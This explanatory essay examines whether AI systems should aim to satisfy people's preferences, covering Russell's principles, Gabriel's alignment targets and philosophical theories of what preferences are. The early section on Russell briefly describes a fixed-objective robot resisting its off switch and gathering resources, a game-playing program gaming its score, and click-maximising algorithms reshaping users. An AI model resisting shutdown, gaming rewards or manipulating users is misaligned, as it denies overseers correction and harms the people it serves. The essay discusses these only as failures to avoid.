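# Should AI systems satisfy people's preferences, and what is a preference?

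## The proposal that AI should satisfy preferences

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in line with what people want or value. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Iason Gabriel, 2020) splits this effort into a technical part (how to make a machine reliably follow a principle) and a normative part (which principles to build in). Any answer to the normative part names an alignment target, the standard that designers want an AI system's conduct to meet. One of the best-known proposals for this target is that an advanced AI system should act to satisfy people's preferences. To prefer one thing to another is, roughly, to favour it when comparing the two.

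### Russell's three principles

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Human Compatible* (2019), gave the proposal its standard form. He wrote the book for general readers, though he also hoped to get AI specialists to rethink their basic assumptions, and its central worry is how people can keep power over machines more powerful than they are. His answer rests on three principles, which he repeats in the essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. In paraphrase:

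1. The machine has one objective, which is to realise human preferences as fully as it can.
2. At the start, the machine does not know what those preferences are.
3. Whatever it learns about them comes, in the end, from how humans behave.

Russell addresses these principles to the people who design AI systems. He does not intend engineers to program them into a machine as rules, like the three laws in Isaac Asimov's robot stories. King (2020), reporting on a talk by Russell for the University of California San Diego, calls the principles informal and describes designers using them during development.

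His argument starts from how most AI work is done. People specify an objective, and the machine finds actions that can be expected to achieve it. A route planner minimises travel time. A reinforcement learning program, which learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, maximises the total reward. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) calls this the standard model and considers it a mistake despite its past success. It works for chess, where the rules define winning, but outside such games nobody can list everything that matters, with the right weights and exceptions.

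It is easy to find small failures in which a machine does what its designers asked for but not what they wanted. Gabriel cites a program that learned to maximise its score in the racing game CoastRunners by going round in circles for ever, without finishing the race. Dorsa Sadigh, who studies human-robot interaction at Stanford, told Quanta Magazine that anyone would say they want "collision avoidance" from a self-driving car, but that in San Francisco she has often been stuck behind one that had stalled in front of something like a plastic bag.

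A boat going in circles is harmless, but Russell worries about the same error in a much more capable machine, because a fixed objective gives such a machine a reason to obstruct anyone who tries to correct it. His quip, which 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe* repeats, is that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. A robot whose only objective is to fetch coffee needs no survival instinct to resist its off switch, because it can't fetch coffee when it's off. The same reasoning gives it grounds to acquire resources and to prevent interference early.

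Russell also gives a present-day example, which is weaker than the rest. He holds that social media algorithms that select content to maximise clicks learn to change their users into people whose clicks are easier to predict. This is a convincing account of what such an objective rewards, but the essay offers little evidence that it has happened. It cites a magazine article that Russell co-wrote, and he claims only that the effect "may be contributing" to polarisation. The case against fixed objectives doesn't depend on this example.

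The second principle is his repair, and it takes some care to see why it helps, because one kind of uncertainty changes nothing. Suppose a medical system does not know whether a patient cares more about living long or about living without pain, and gives the two even odds. With invented numbers, let aggressive treatment score 10 if she wants a long life and 0 if she wants comfort, let palliative care score the reverse, and let a middle course score 6 either way. If the system can learn nothing more, it compares the averages, which are 5, 5 and 6, and picks the middle course. A machine with a fixed objective that blended the two aims half and half would do exactly the same. But if the system can ask the patient first, it can expect a score of 10, so the question is worth 4 points. All of the new behaviour comes from the chance of further evidence. That chance gives the machine a reason to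 ask and to wait, and to treat a hand moving towards the off switch as news about what the person wants. (Russell and his colleagues work this out in formal models called assistance games.)

This is a good argument for uncertainty but a much weaker one for preferences. A machine that was uncertain about what its user had meant, what was good for her, or what morality required would have the same reasons to ask and to accept correction, as long as it took people's reactions as evidence.

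Russell's separate argument for the first principle is that people are entitled to pursue their own objectives and machines are not, so machines should pursue ours. In the 80,000 Hours interview he grants that this sounds like "motherhood and apple pie", but replies that the standard model never required a machine to be good for human beings. He also uses the word "preferences" broadly. He thinks the first principle covers self-preservation, for which Asimov needed a separate law, because a broken machine is no use to anyone. He thinks it covers autonomy too, because people do not want to become feeble and dependent, so a well-designed machine would sometimes refuse to tie your shoelaces. *If We Succeed* gives an equally broad technical definition, in which preferences range over "lotteries over complete futures", a lottery being a set of outcomes with a probability attached to each.

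Russell's notion of preference is so wide that he can answer almost any objection to the proposal by adding another preference to the list. This makes the first principle hard to refute, but it also makes it hard to say what a machine following it should do when, for example, you want your shoes tied but also want to remain able to tie them yourself.

### Options, rankings and utility

Ana watches videos past midnight every night. She says she would rather sleep, and she has asked her AI assistant to run her evenings.

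Ana's options are the things she might compare, such as going to bed at eleven, midnight or one, and she can choose only one of them tonight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation. It is subjective because it belongs to someone, and comparative because it involves two options, unlike the judgement that sleep is good. If Ana favours eleven over midnight, she has a (strict) preference for eleven. If the two are equal in value to her, she is indifferent between them. Her preferences form a ranking when, for every pair of options, she either prefers one or is indifferent, and her comparisons are consistent. For example, if she prefers eleven to midnight and midnight to one, she also prefers eleven to one.

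A utility function turns a person's ranking of options into numbers. It assigns numbers so that *u*(*x*) is greater than *u*(*y*) exactly when the person prefers *x* to *y*, and the two are equal when the person is indifferent. For Ana, 3, 2 and 1 would work, and so would 300, 2 and 1. When the numbers record only a ranking, only their order matters, so they don't measure how badly she wants to sleep.

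How one describes the options matters. Economists usually let people rank bundles of goods, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that whether someone prefers a load of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether she means to heat a room or build a shelter. She cares about what she can get out of the goods. Similarly, Ana may prefer one more video to no more video and still prefer a rested tomorrow to a tired one. Russell's complete futures avoid this problem, but they are so large that nobody has ever compared two of them.

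Two more terms distinguish preferences by how an observer learns about them. A stated preference is one that a person reports when asked to compare options. A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from her choices. Ana says she prefers sleep but chooses videos night after night, so her stated and revealed preferences differ.

Russell began with human experience and came to preferences later. He told Quanta Magazine that in 2014 it struck him that the purpose of AI was "the aggregate quality of human experience". Some months later, the question of how a machine could know about that experience led him to methods for learning what people prefer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar, much earlier move in economics. Economists used to mostly agree that people act in pursuit of pleasure. "Utility" was a quantity of pleasure, and to prefer something was to get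 more pleasure from it. Irving Fisher (1892) and Vilfredo Pareto (1909) attacked this picture. Pareto argued that nobody had an accurate way to measure pleasure, so social scientists should confine themselves to judgements of more and less. In 1934 John Hicks and R. G. D. Allen went further and argued for abandoning cardinal utility, the kind whose magnitudes are meaningful, though they still took preferences to be evaluations in people's minds. Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define preference by choice. Frank Ramsey (1926) and then John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern (1944) did find a way to give utility numbers meaningful magnitudes, but they derived the numbers from preferences rather than pleasure.

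When utility meant pleasure, an economist could explain why it was good for Ana to get what she preferred. That explanation was lost when utility came to mean only a ranking of her preferences. Anyone who claims that satisfying those preferences is good for her now needs another reason.

### Six targets and one assistant

AI systems could aim at things other than satisfying preferences, and Gabriel lists six possible targets that a lot of later work has adopted. He mainly considers the simple case of one person and one AI system. The table applies his six targets to Ana.

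| Target | What the assistant follows | What it does tonight | Trouble that Gabriel sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Ana's words, taken literally | Takes over supper and phone calls as well, since she said "evenings" | Literalism: King Midas got the golden touch he asked for |
| Expressed intentions | What she meant | Stops the videos in time for bed and leaves the rest alone | People can mean to do foolish or harmful things |
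| Revealed preferences | What her behaviour shows she prefers | Plays the next video | People choose things that harm them |
| Informed preferences | What she would want if rational and informed | Does what a clear-headed Ana would pick, perhaps one video and then bed | The assistant has to correct the preferences it observes |
| Interests | What is objectively best for her | Protects her sleep, even if she objects | Other people have claims too |
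| Values | What it morally ought to do, as she or her society defines it | Depends on the principle; one that prized autonomy would let her overrule the bedtime | Whose values, and who picks them |

The second and third rows require opposite actions from an assistant with the same information. Better data about Ana would not remove the conflict, because a thousand more nights of viewing would only add evidence that she chooses videos, and another conversation would add evidence that she means to stop.

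An AI could follow people's informed preferences as a compromise, and these may well be what people mean when they say an AI should give us what we "really" want. But following them doesn't guarantee that Ana gets to bed. Gabriel cites David Hume's view that full information and good reasoning are compatible with any end, including ends that harm the person who has them. Ana may know precisely how the late nights harm her and still want them, because those are the only hours she has to herself. An assistant that follows her informed preferences would then let the videos run, while one that follows her interests might still turn them off. Even if both assistants favored an early night, only the first would have to count that as a mistake and change course if it learned that a clear-headed Ana would stay up.

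It is not obvious which row Russell belongs in. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) lists him among those who want to align AI with human preferences, and Gabriel discusses the work on assistance games under revealed preferences. But Russell counts much more than choices as behaviour. He also treats commands, requests, permissions and doing nothing as evidence of preferences. By that standard, Ana's request to her assistant and her viewing are both behaviour, and the third principle does not settle which should weigh more. Russell also insists that actions often fail to reflect preferences. A machine that watched someone lose at chess and assumed she was perfectly rational would have to conclude that she preferred to lose. So he needs an underlying preference that actions can express badly, which puts him nearer to the fourth row than to the third. Not all the objections to revealed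 preferences therefore apply directly to him, but he faces the fourth row's difficulty of explaining how to correct for the mismatch between actions and preferences.

Gabriel favours values, in the form of principles that people with different moral beliefs could support. *Position* (2024) follows him in taking values as the goal. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) also aims to align AI with values but argues that Gabriel's definition of them is too vague to use. The complaint is fair, because the last row of the table is the only one from which no order follows until somebody supplies a principle.

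In practice, according to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), existing efforts to align AI systems rely heavily on preferences, for instance by giving users what their clicks suggest they want, even as a consensus is emerging that revealed preferences are not enough. Theorists still use Russell's framework. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) starts from his principles to develop a formal account of assistance. *Admissibility Alignment* (2026) adopts the idea that alignment means choosing policies under uncertainty, but objects that work in this tradition has offered little on how to evaluate a system once it is in use.

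### What the proposal needs

It takes at least four claims to get from "AI should satisfy people's preferences" to an assistant that does right by Ana, and any one of them could be false even if the others are true.

The proposal requires that people have preferences for an AI to find. Perhaps Ana has no settled ranking of sleep and videos, and forms a different one each time she is asked or sees a play button. An assistant would then be searching for a real preference that doesn't exist.

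If the preferences exist, the assistant has to be able to find them. Ana's late nights are equally consistent with a love of videos, a love of sleep combined with weak self-control, or a dread of the next working day. Russell regards the gap between what people do and what they prefer as a serious open problem. He regards changes in preferences as another, because the machine must decide whether to serve the preferences Ana has now or those she will have in ten years, and shaping her preferences might be easier than satisfying them.

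Then satisfying Ana's preferences has to be either good for her or something the assistant owes her. These claims are different, since a doctor may think a patient's choice is bad for him and still think he has a right to make it. Someone could think the same about Ana and her videos. Neither of Russell's two essays lists this step among its open problems, which is odd, because most of the problems Gabriel finds with revealed preferences arise at this step. He notes that people prefer things that harm them, and that people who have had little learn not to want much.

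If Ana shares a room with someone who wants the light off at ten, the assistant needs a way to combine their two rankings, but neither ranking shows how to weigh one person's dark room against the other's last video. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* names how to combine different people's preferences as the open question that bears most directly on moral philosophy and the social sciences. The difficulties it mentions include people with evil preferences and people who want to have more than their neighbours.

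## What kind of thing a preference is

Before an AI system can look for people's preferences, its designers need some idea of what a preference is. Philosophers and economists disagree about this, and most of their debate concerns economics. Behaviourists say a preference is a pattern in what someone chooses. Mentalists say it is a state of mind that lies behind the choices. Others say it is a disposition, a standing tendency to choose one thing over another in certain circumstances, and leave open what produces the tendency.

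### Patterns of choice

Behaviourists about preference usually trace their view to Samuelson's 1938 paper on consumers. Economists explained what people buy by how they rank goods, but nobody could observe these rankings. Samuelson wanted to get the same results about demand from observable choices, "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis". Guala (2019) explains in *Preferences: Neither Behavioural nor Mental* that Samuelson relied on one simple restriction, that a person who selects one batch of goods over another does not also select the second over the first.

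Economists now state the idea with a choice function. Call a set of available options a menu. For every menu *B*, the function *C* gives a set *C*(*B*) of options from that menu that the person has not ruled out. The set can contain several options but, unless the menu is empty, it must contain at least one. Samuelson's restriction then becomes the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference:

Suppose a menu contains both *X* and *Y*, and *X* is an acceptable choice from it. Then on any menu that contains *X*, if *Y* is an acceptable choice, *X* must be one too.

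If you accept *X* when you could have had *Y*, then you should never accept *Y* and turn down *X* when both are on the menu.

When someone's choices obey the axiom on every menu, an economist can infer a ranking from them. *X* ranks at least as high as *Y* if she accepted *X* from some menu that also contained *Y*, and strictly higher if she also never accepted *Y* from a menu that contained *X*. Behaviourists think a preference is nothing more than such a ranking. Samuelson could not recover all of the older theory of demand with his axiom, but Hendrik Houthakker did so in 1950 with a stronger one, and in 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to build a utility function from a finite record of choices. Economists use such functions to predict what people will choose from new menus, which is useful whether or not the behaviourists are right.

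A mathematical choice function lists every option the person would have accepted, while an observer normally sees only the one they took. If a shopper who is indifferent between two identical tins takes the left one, her choice looks the same as it would if she preferred it.

According to Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, "revealed preference theory" can mean the research programme that produced these tools, the claim that economists should use only choices as evidence, or the claim that preferences are just patterns of choice. The last claim is independent of the tools, though it is easy to mistakenly infer it from them. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, draw a comparison with archaeology, where the evidence is old pots and pans but the theories are about how people lived. Similarly, an observer whose only evidence was choices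 could treat them as evidence of something other than choices.

Samuelson himself may not have held the last claim. Guala notes that historians now doubt he was a committed behaviourist, and that the phrase "revealed preference" does not appear in the 1938 paper. Samuelson introduced the phrase in 1948, and it suggests that choices reveal something other than the choices themselves. The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer are a clearer case. Dietrich and List attribute to them the view that two economic theories with the same implications for choice have the same content.

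### Choices depend on beliefs

Hausman (2023), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, renews a case against behaviourism that he has made for more than twenty years. He points out that people choose based on what they believe as well as what they prefer. In an example from his earlier work, Romeo takes poison because he thinks Juliet is dead. She is alive, so Romeo chose death when life with Juliet was available. If preferences were patterns of choice, Romeo would have preferred death to life with Juliet, which is plainly wrong.

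Guala gives a similar example, in which two people with opposite preferences make the same choice. Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio but believes it is closed, so he goes to Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent goes to Bella Napoli because he prefers it.

A behaviourist could add beliefs to the record, but then she needs to find out what people believe. She can infer this from their actions only if she already knows what they are trying to achieve. If Tony walks past Vesuvio, he may think it is closed or he may dislike the pizza. Asking him doesn't avoid the circularity because, as Hausman points out, accepting the answer "I believe it's closed" assumes that the speaker wants to tell the truth.

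Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, replies by accepting what she calls a "limited mentalism" about options. Beliefs help determine which options we should model someone as choosing between, but the preference itself is still a matter of choice among those options. Romeo believed Juliet was dead, so his options were death and life without her, and his choice shows a preference between these two only. In an example of Thoma's, Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi believing it is avocado, and for the same reason counts as having chosen avocado.

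The reply gets the preferences right but gives up much of what made behaviourism attractive. Hausman notes that Tony and Vincent no longer make the same choice on this account. Tony chooses Bella Napoli when he can't have Vesuvio, and Vincent chooses it when he can, but nobody watching them walk in could tell the difference. Thoma can answer that economists don't need to explain how anyone works out other people's beliefs. That is reasonable for someone studying shoppers who can see what is on the shelf, but an assistant deciding whether to fetch Romeo's poison would need to work out what Romeo believes.

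People also have preferences between things they can never choose between. Someone with a lottery ticket prefers winning to losing, but she could choose only whether to buy the ticket. A voter can choose whom to vote for but not who wins, yet Hausman argues that her preference about who wins explains her vote. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that affect one another, depends on such preferences. If I move first and your move then settles the result, I have to compare outcomes that only you can choose between. Nobody could define the game if I had no preferences among those outcomes.

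The natural answer is to count hypothetical choices. The ticket holder would choose to win if someone let her, and Thoma's definition of preference covers what a person does or would choose. Some such extension is unavoidable, because people can prefer one option to another without ever having had to choose between them. Hausman has never had to choose between bran flakes and toast with marmalade, and may well prefer one of them. But nobody can observe a choice that never happened. The claim that he would choose the toast is a prediction, and if it is true now, something about him now must make it true. Hausman takes this to be a disposition to choose the toast if he believed both were available, and he counts such a disposition as a mental preference. Strict behaviourism does seem to fail here, although calling every such disposition mental is a further step.

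A behaviourist might ask the ticket holder what she prefers and treat her answer as more behaviour, an option the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions. But in answering, she chooses what to say, and whether that choice reflects a preference about winning or about the impression she makes again depends on her beliefs and aims.

Critics also object that if preferring the vegetarian dish just is choosing it, then "she chose it because she preferred it" explains nothing, since it means only that she chose it because she chose it. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that this objection assumes the wrong view of explanation. On a unificationist view, roughly, we explain facts by fitting many of them into a few patterns, so a ranking that sums up a thousand purchases can explain each of them. This is plausible for a thousand purchases, but it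 does little to explain Romeo's choice, because he chooses only once.

### When the menu changes the choice

Even someone with no false beliefs can break the Weak Axiom for good reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two examples.

Erna is at an acquaintance's house for dinner, and for dessert she can have the last apple in the fruit basket or nothing. She is polite, so she takes nothing. If there had also been an orange, she would have taken the apple. So *C*({apple, nothing}) = {nothing}, while *C*({apple, nothing, orange}) = {apple}. She chooses the apple over nothing only when there is also an orange, which the axiom forbids, even though neither her taste for apples nor her manners have changed.

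In the other example, a visitor stays at a friend's house for tea when the alternative is going home. On the next visit the friend offers a choice between tea and cocaine, and the visitor hurries home, despite still liking tea. Here *C*({tea, home}) = {tea} and *C*({tea, home, cocaine}) = {home}.

An obvious repair is to describe the options in more detail. Taking the last piece of fruit then counts as a different option from taking an apple and leaving an orange, so Erna never reverses her preference. Hausman applies the same repair to someone who prefers bread to cereal when there is butter and cereal to bread when there isn't. Her preferences look stable again once "bread when butter is available" counts as a separate option.

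This is sensible in both cases, but if every option's description includes the menu it comes from, no option ever appears on two menus, and nobody can break the axiom. So the observer needs a principle for when two options are really different. The best candidate is that they differ when the chooser cares about the difference. Being the last apple matters to Erna because she is polite, but it wouldn't matter to a ruder guest. The observer then has to know something about what Erna cares about before writing down her menu, even though Erna's choices from menus were supposed to reveal what she cares about.

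The cocaine example is harder to handle than the fruit baskets, because anyone can see that one basket has an orange in it and the other doesn't. The friend may have had cocaine in the cupboard on both visits, in which case only the visitor's beliefs about the host changed. Redescribing the option as "tea with someone who keeps cocaine" then wouldn't distinguish the visits, because the description is true of both, although the visitor knew it only on the second. To save the axiom, we must describe options as the chooser sees them. Thoma's limited mentalism allows this, but the axiom then no longer restricts observable behaviour alone.

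Hausman treats the axiom's requirement that preferences stay stable across menus as an idealisation. Whether Jack wants two scoops of ice cream or one depends on how much dinner he has eaten, whether he is on a diet and whether the ice cream might drip on his suit. If we tried to include every such factor in his options, they would have to be as large as Russell's complete futures. In practice we can ignore most of these factors when nothing that matters to Jack varies between the cases we are comparing. This seems right, and it makes breaches of the axiom modestly useful. When Erna turns down an apple she would have taken yesterday, an observer has reason to ask what was different today before concluding that she has changed her mind or is irrational.

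### Total comparative evaluations

Hausman argues that a preference is a total comparative evaluation, a person's judgement that one option is better than another, taking into account everything she considers relevant. He bases this on how economists use the word. They hold that a person's preferences, beliefs and constraints together determine what she chooses, so anything else that influences her choice must already be part of her preferences. If her ranking of the options left out her moral commitments, for example, predictions based on it would be wrong whenever those commitments changed her choice.

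On this account, Erna's appetite and her manners both shape a single ranking, which puts taking nothing above taking the last apple. Most people would instead say that Erna preferred the apple but was too polite to take it. Hausman accepts that this is a technical sense of "preference". He thinks it is a good modelling choice for predicting behaviour but a very poor one for understanding how people deliberate.

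A total evaluation need not be careful, so a preference in Hausman's sense need not be an informed one. It can rest on a whim or on ignorance of something important, and the person might abandon it if they thought again. Romeo's judgement that death is better than life without Juliet is probably rash, but it is still his preference.

Angner (2018), in *What Preferences Really Are*, rejects both Hausman's claim that economists use this notion and his claim that they are right to. Angner reads Hausman as committed to the view that people form preferences by weighing very many partial evaluations, and he thinks cognitive science has more or less refuted that view. He also argues that economists don't need an explicit definition of preference.

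In his 2023 reply, Hausman says he never meant to claim that people do so much mental work. Nobody could rank every possible alternative consistently, he says, and economists who assume such rankings are simplifying. He now explains that by calling preferences evaluations he means only that they are "rankings that influence choices", whatever their source. He still thinks a definition is worth having, because economists who lack one say things about preferences that their own work contradicts, such as that preferences are choices.

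This answers the complaint about mental work, but it also leaves the account with less content. If any ranking that influences choice is an evaluation, then a gut aversion or an old habit can be one, and it is no longer obvious why we should call it a judgement. Angner may be right about the definition for economists who want to forecast demand. Someone deciding whether AI should satisfy preferences needs more than a definition, because the axioms of choice put no limits on what people prefer. Hausman observes that a person who consistently sought pain and suffering for herself could satisfy the axioms.

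Thoma has a different objection to mentalism, which both Beck and Hausman discuss. Suppose someone drinks coffee one morning because she prefers its taste to tea's, and drinks tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. To fit both choices into one consistent ranking, a decision theorist has to distinguish coffee on a quiet day from coffee before a meeting, and so on for everything else that might matter. But on the quiet day she only thinks that she likes coffee, and doesn't form any judgement about coffee on days without meetings. Thoma concludes that the finely divided preferences of decision theory are not states of mind.

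Hausman replies that choices are no more finely divided than thoughts are. The observer sees only that she chooses coffee one day and tea the next, and even after months of watching, he may be surprised on the morning she has a sore throat. Behaviourists therefore have to idealise as much as mentalists do. This is a good answer to the claim that behaviourism does better, but it doesn't refute Thoma's observation that on the quiet day she would have chosen tea if there had been a meeting, even though she hadn't thought about it.

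### Dispositions

Guala's account, which treats preferences as belief-dependent dispositions, fits this case well. When we say that salt is soluble, we mean that it dissolves if we put it in water, and we can know this without knowing any chemistry. Similarly, when we say that someone has a preference, we mean that something about her leads to certain choices in certain circumstances, which include her beliefs. Guala calls that something the causal basis, and it can differ from case to case.

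For example, Tony once felt sick after eating pepperoni pizza, and he has turned it down three times since. The first time, he recoiled from it instinctively. The second time, he felt nothing, but he remembered the food poisoning and decided against it. The third time, he avoided it out of habit. If a preference has to be a considered judgement, Tony had one only the second time. Guala says that Tony had the same preference all three times, which is surely the more useful description for someone choosing a pizza for him.

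Guala thinks preferences explain a regular pattern of behaviour only if it responds to incentives. Tony's preference for Pizza Vesuvio helps to explain why he usually eats there and also why he would go elsewhere if it charged five dollars more. Preferences would not explain a man's cocaine habit if it did not respond to incentives at all, though Guala admits that few real addictions are so rigid. He is willing to ascribe preferences to animals because their behaviour also responds to incentives. Hermit crabs that receive electric shocks are slower to leave a good shell than a poor one, and laboratory mice that have to work for different types of water adjust their effort along a regular demand curve.

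Guala's account also lets him ascribe preferences to groups. Vince likes mountains and Margie likes the sea, so their family spends half of each holiday in each place. An economist can describe the household as preferring an even mixture, though nobody in it does. A rule the family adopted explains this preference, much as a voting procedure could explain a hiring committee's preferences and machinery could explain a robot's. Guala uses the slogan "Sociology for committees, engineering for robots, and psychology for humans" to say which field explains the preferences of each.

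Functionalists start from nearly the same place but conclude that preferences are mental. In Dietrich and List's version, mental states are at least partly states that play a certain role for an agent. Beliefs represent the world to the agent, and preferences motivate action. They regard such states as no less real than electrons, which nobody observes directly either. Guala accepts that preferences play this role but thinks that "mental" means too little here to be useful to economists. Those who want more psychology in economics want to know how human minds work, and that won't explain what a committee does. The disagreement is partly about the word "mental" and partly about whether a single science could explain the preferences of people, committees and crabs. Guala doubts that it could, and his doubts seem well founded.

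Don Ross, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses under functionalism, is friendlier to revealed preference theory. In his 2005 book he argues that its terms refer to something real when they help explain and predict behaviour in a way that no existing alternative does. On this view, the preferences of a person, an animal or a machine are real if we need them in our best theories of its behaviour.

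The positions have moved closer. Hausman now accepts Guala's argument that committees, animals and robots can have preferences, and restricts his mentalism to human beings. He has also loosened what he means by "evaluation", so he and Guala now disagree little about people's preferences. Thoma still defends the behavioural view, and argues that economists need not examine the causes of choice. They can then work independently of psychology and neuroscience, avoid committing to a particular theory of how people decide, and apply their models widely. Beck replies that functionalists get the same benefits, because they too can ascribe a preference without knowing what produces it.

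The dispositional account seems the best of the three accounts of what preferences are. It makes sense of Romeo and the ticket holder, and it doesn't require Tony to deliberate about every pizza. But it doesn't suggest why satisfying preferences should matter. Someone who judges that one outcome is better than another at least claims that there is a reason to bring it about, but a tendency to pick something involves no such claim, any more than salt's tendency to dissolve does.

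### Desire, liking, judgement and intention

Preferences are easy to confuse with several other attitudes, and an AI system that picked up one of these instead could go badly wrong.

A preference compares things, whereas a desire can concern just one. Someone may want both coffee and tea, and if she can't have both, it takes a preference to settle which she has. People also have preferences between things they don't want at all, such as having a tooth filled and having it pulled.

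Liking is usually a matter of enjoyment, which is only one part of a total evaluation. Jill, in Hausman's example, can rank options by how much she would enjoy them or by how much they would benefit her uncle, and neither ranking has to match what she prefers overall. Erna likes apples just as much when only one is left, even if she then prefers not to take it.

Judging that something is better for oneself is also different from preferring it. The economist Amartya Sen wrote in 1977 that the normal use of "preference" allows us to identify it with being better off. Hausman's counterexample is Abigail, who can without contradiction prefer that the Republicans regain a majority in the Senate while rightly believing that it will make no difference to her interests, or even that the Democrats would be better for her. Judging that something is better overall is harder for Hausman to separate from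 preference, because he defines preferences as such judgements. On a dispositional account the two are easy to separate, since a man can sincerely judge that he ought to take the stairs and still reliably tend to take the lift.

Preferring something is different from intending it, which means having settled on doing it. A shopper choosing between two identical tins can intend to take the left one without preferring it. A voter can prefer that her candidate win but can't intend it, because the result is not up to her.

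### What an AI system would look for

The three accounts would send an AI system after different evidence. The table shows what it might do with the same cases under each.

| Case | Pattern of choice | Total evaluation | Disposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romeo takes the poison | Record a choice of death over life with Juliet, unless it may also model his beliefs | Find out what he thinks he is choosing between | Predict what he would choose if he knew she was alive |
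| Erna leaves the last apple | Record a breach of the axiom, or split "apple" into two options | Ask what mattered to her | See what she does when there is more fruit |
| The visitor flees the tea | The same, though nothing visible about the tea has changed | Ask what the offer told her about the host | Predict whether she would stay for tea with a host she trusted |
| Someone holds a lottery ticket | Record the purchase, and nothing about winning | Ask which result she thinks better | Work out what she would choose if the result were up to her |
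| A family splits its holiday | Record the bookings | Look for each member's evaluation, since the family has no mind of its own | Learn the family's rule and when it would change |

Stated preferences have a different status on each account. For a behaviourist, stating a preference is another piece of behaviour. A mentalist can treat the statement as testimony, honest or not, about the speaker's evaluation. On a dispositional account, it shows how she responds when asked a question. How far this carries over to other situations has to be investigated.

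When people act on false beliefs, giving up behaviourism is roughly all an assistant needs to do to draw Russell's distinction between what people do and what they prefer. Russell's losing chess player is in the same position as Romeo if he misjudged his moves. Ana is a harder case, because she knows that another video will keep her up. If her preferences determine her choices, as in the economists' model that Hausman describes, then at one in the morning her total evaluation favours the video, whatever she says about sleep. Hausman can reply that real people's preferences often fail to fit the model, and he does say that we learn little from it when desire and self-command conflict. But then the assistant needs some other way to decide that her judgement in favour of sleep is her preference and the late-night choice is a lapse.

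On a dispositional account, Ana has at least two tendencies. At noon, thinking about the day ahead, she would choose an early night, and after midnight, when the next video is about to start, she would choose to watch it. Both tendencies are real, and the account does not rank one above the other.

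## What structure preferences have, and where it gives out

At noon Ana prefers to go to bed early, but after midnight she prefers to watch another video. No single ranking can contain both preferences, so decision theorists would normally treat them as separate rankings held at different times and ask whether each is internally consistent.

A person's preferences form a ranking if they are complete and transitive. They are complete if, for any two options, she prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if, whenever she likes *X* at least as much as *Y*, and *Y* at least as much as *Z*, she likes *X* at least as much as *Z*. For a finite list of options, these two conditions guarantee that there is a utility function that represents her preferences.

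People usually don't need complete preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone who has to choose one of five objects and knows which she likes best has no reason to rank the other four.

### From a ranking to a scale

A utility function for sure outcomes records only their order. Von Neumann and Morgenstern got more out of preferences by asking how a person ranks gambles. Their theorem has four axioms:

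1. Completeness. She can compare any two gambles.
2. Transitivity. Her comparisons of gambles carry over.
3. Independence. If she prefers *X* to *Y*, she also prefers a 30% chance of *X* to a 30% chance of *Y* when the other 70% is the same in both gambles. The same goes for any other probability above zero.
4. Continuity. If she prefers *A* to *B* and *B* to *C*, some gamble between *A* and *C* is exactly as good to her as *B*.

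If her preferences satisfy all four, there is a utility function such that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility, which is the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose Ana prefers eight hours of sleep (*A*) to six (*B*), and six to four (*C*). Let *A* have utility 1 and *C* utility 0. These two numbers are arbitrary, like the freezing and boiling points on a thermometer. Now offer her a choice between six hours for certain and a gamble that gives eight hours with probability *p* and four otherwise, and vary *p* until she is indifferent. If that happens at 70%, then

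*u*(*B*) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

This procedure is the standard gamble, and its results predict choices that Ana has never considered. Suppose she is offered a coin toss between six hours and four. By independence, we can replace the six hours with the gamble she finds equally good, which turns the coin toss into a 35% chance of eight hours and a 65% chance of four. She should therefore prefer a gamble with a 40% chance of eight hours and a 60% chance of four to the coin toss.

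The zero point and the unit are still arbitrary. The numbers 12, 11.4 and 10 would describe Ana's preferences just as well as 1, 0.7 and 0. The step from four hours to six is 7/3 the size of the step from six to eight on both scales, so that ratio is meaningful. Saying that six hours is 70% as good as eight is meaningless, because the same calculation gives 95% on the other scale.

Six hours has utility 0.7 for Ana because she is indifferent at 70%, not the other way around. The number represents her ranking of gambles, so it can't explain that ranking. Someone who needed sleep exactly as much as Ana but hated taking risks might refuse to gamble for less than a 90% chance, and six hours would then have utility 0.9 for him. The axioms also don't determine whether sleep is good for either of them.

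### The money pump

The best-known argument for transitivity is that people who violate it will lose money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the idea to Ramsey and gives the example of a stamp collector who prefers stamp *A* to *B*, *B* to *C*, and *C* to *A*. She will pay 10 cents to swap any stamp for one she prefers.

1. She walks into a shop with *A*. The dealer offers *C* for *A* and 10 cents, and she accepts.
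2. He offers *B* for *C* and another 10 cents, and she accepts.
3. He offers *A* for *B* and another 10 cents, and she accepts.

She now has the stamp she came with and 30 cents less, and the dealer can start again.

The argument depends on two assumptions. The first is that the stamps can be combined with something else, here money, so that the collector can compare "*C* and 10 cents poorer" with "*A*". The second is that the next swap is always worth some money to her, however many trades she has already made. A collector who lost interest in stamps after paying 30 cents would refuse the fourth trade.

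She would also be safer if she looked ahead. Suppose she knows that the dealer will offer these three trades and will stop as soon as she refuses one. She can work out that if she accepts the second trade, she will accept the third too, and end up with *A* again, having paid 30 cents. She would rather have *C* and be 10 cents poorer, so she makes the first trade and refuses the second. She ends up with a stamp she prefers to the one she brought. Defenders of the argument have devised more elaborate pumps for people who look ahead, so foresight isn't complete protection.

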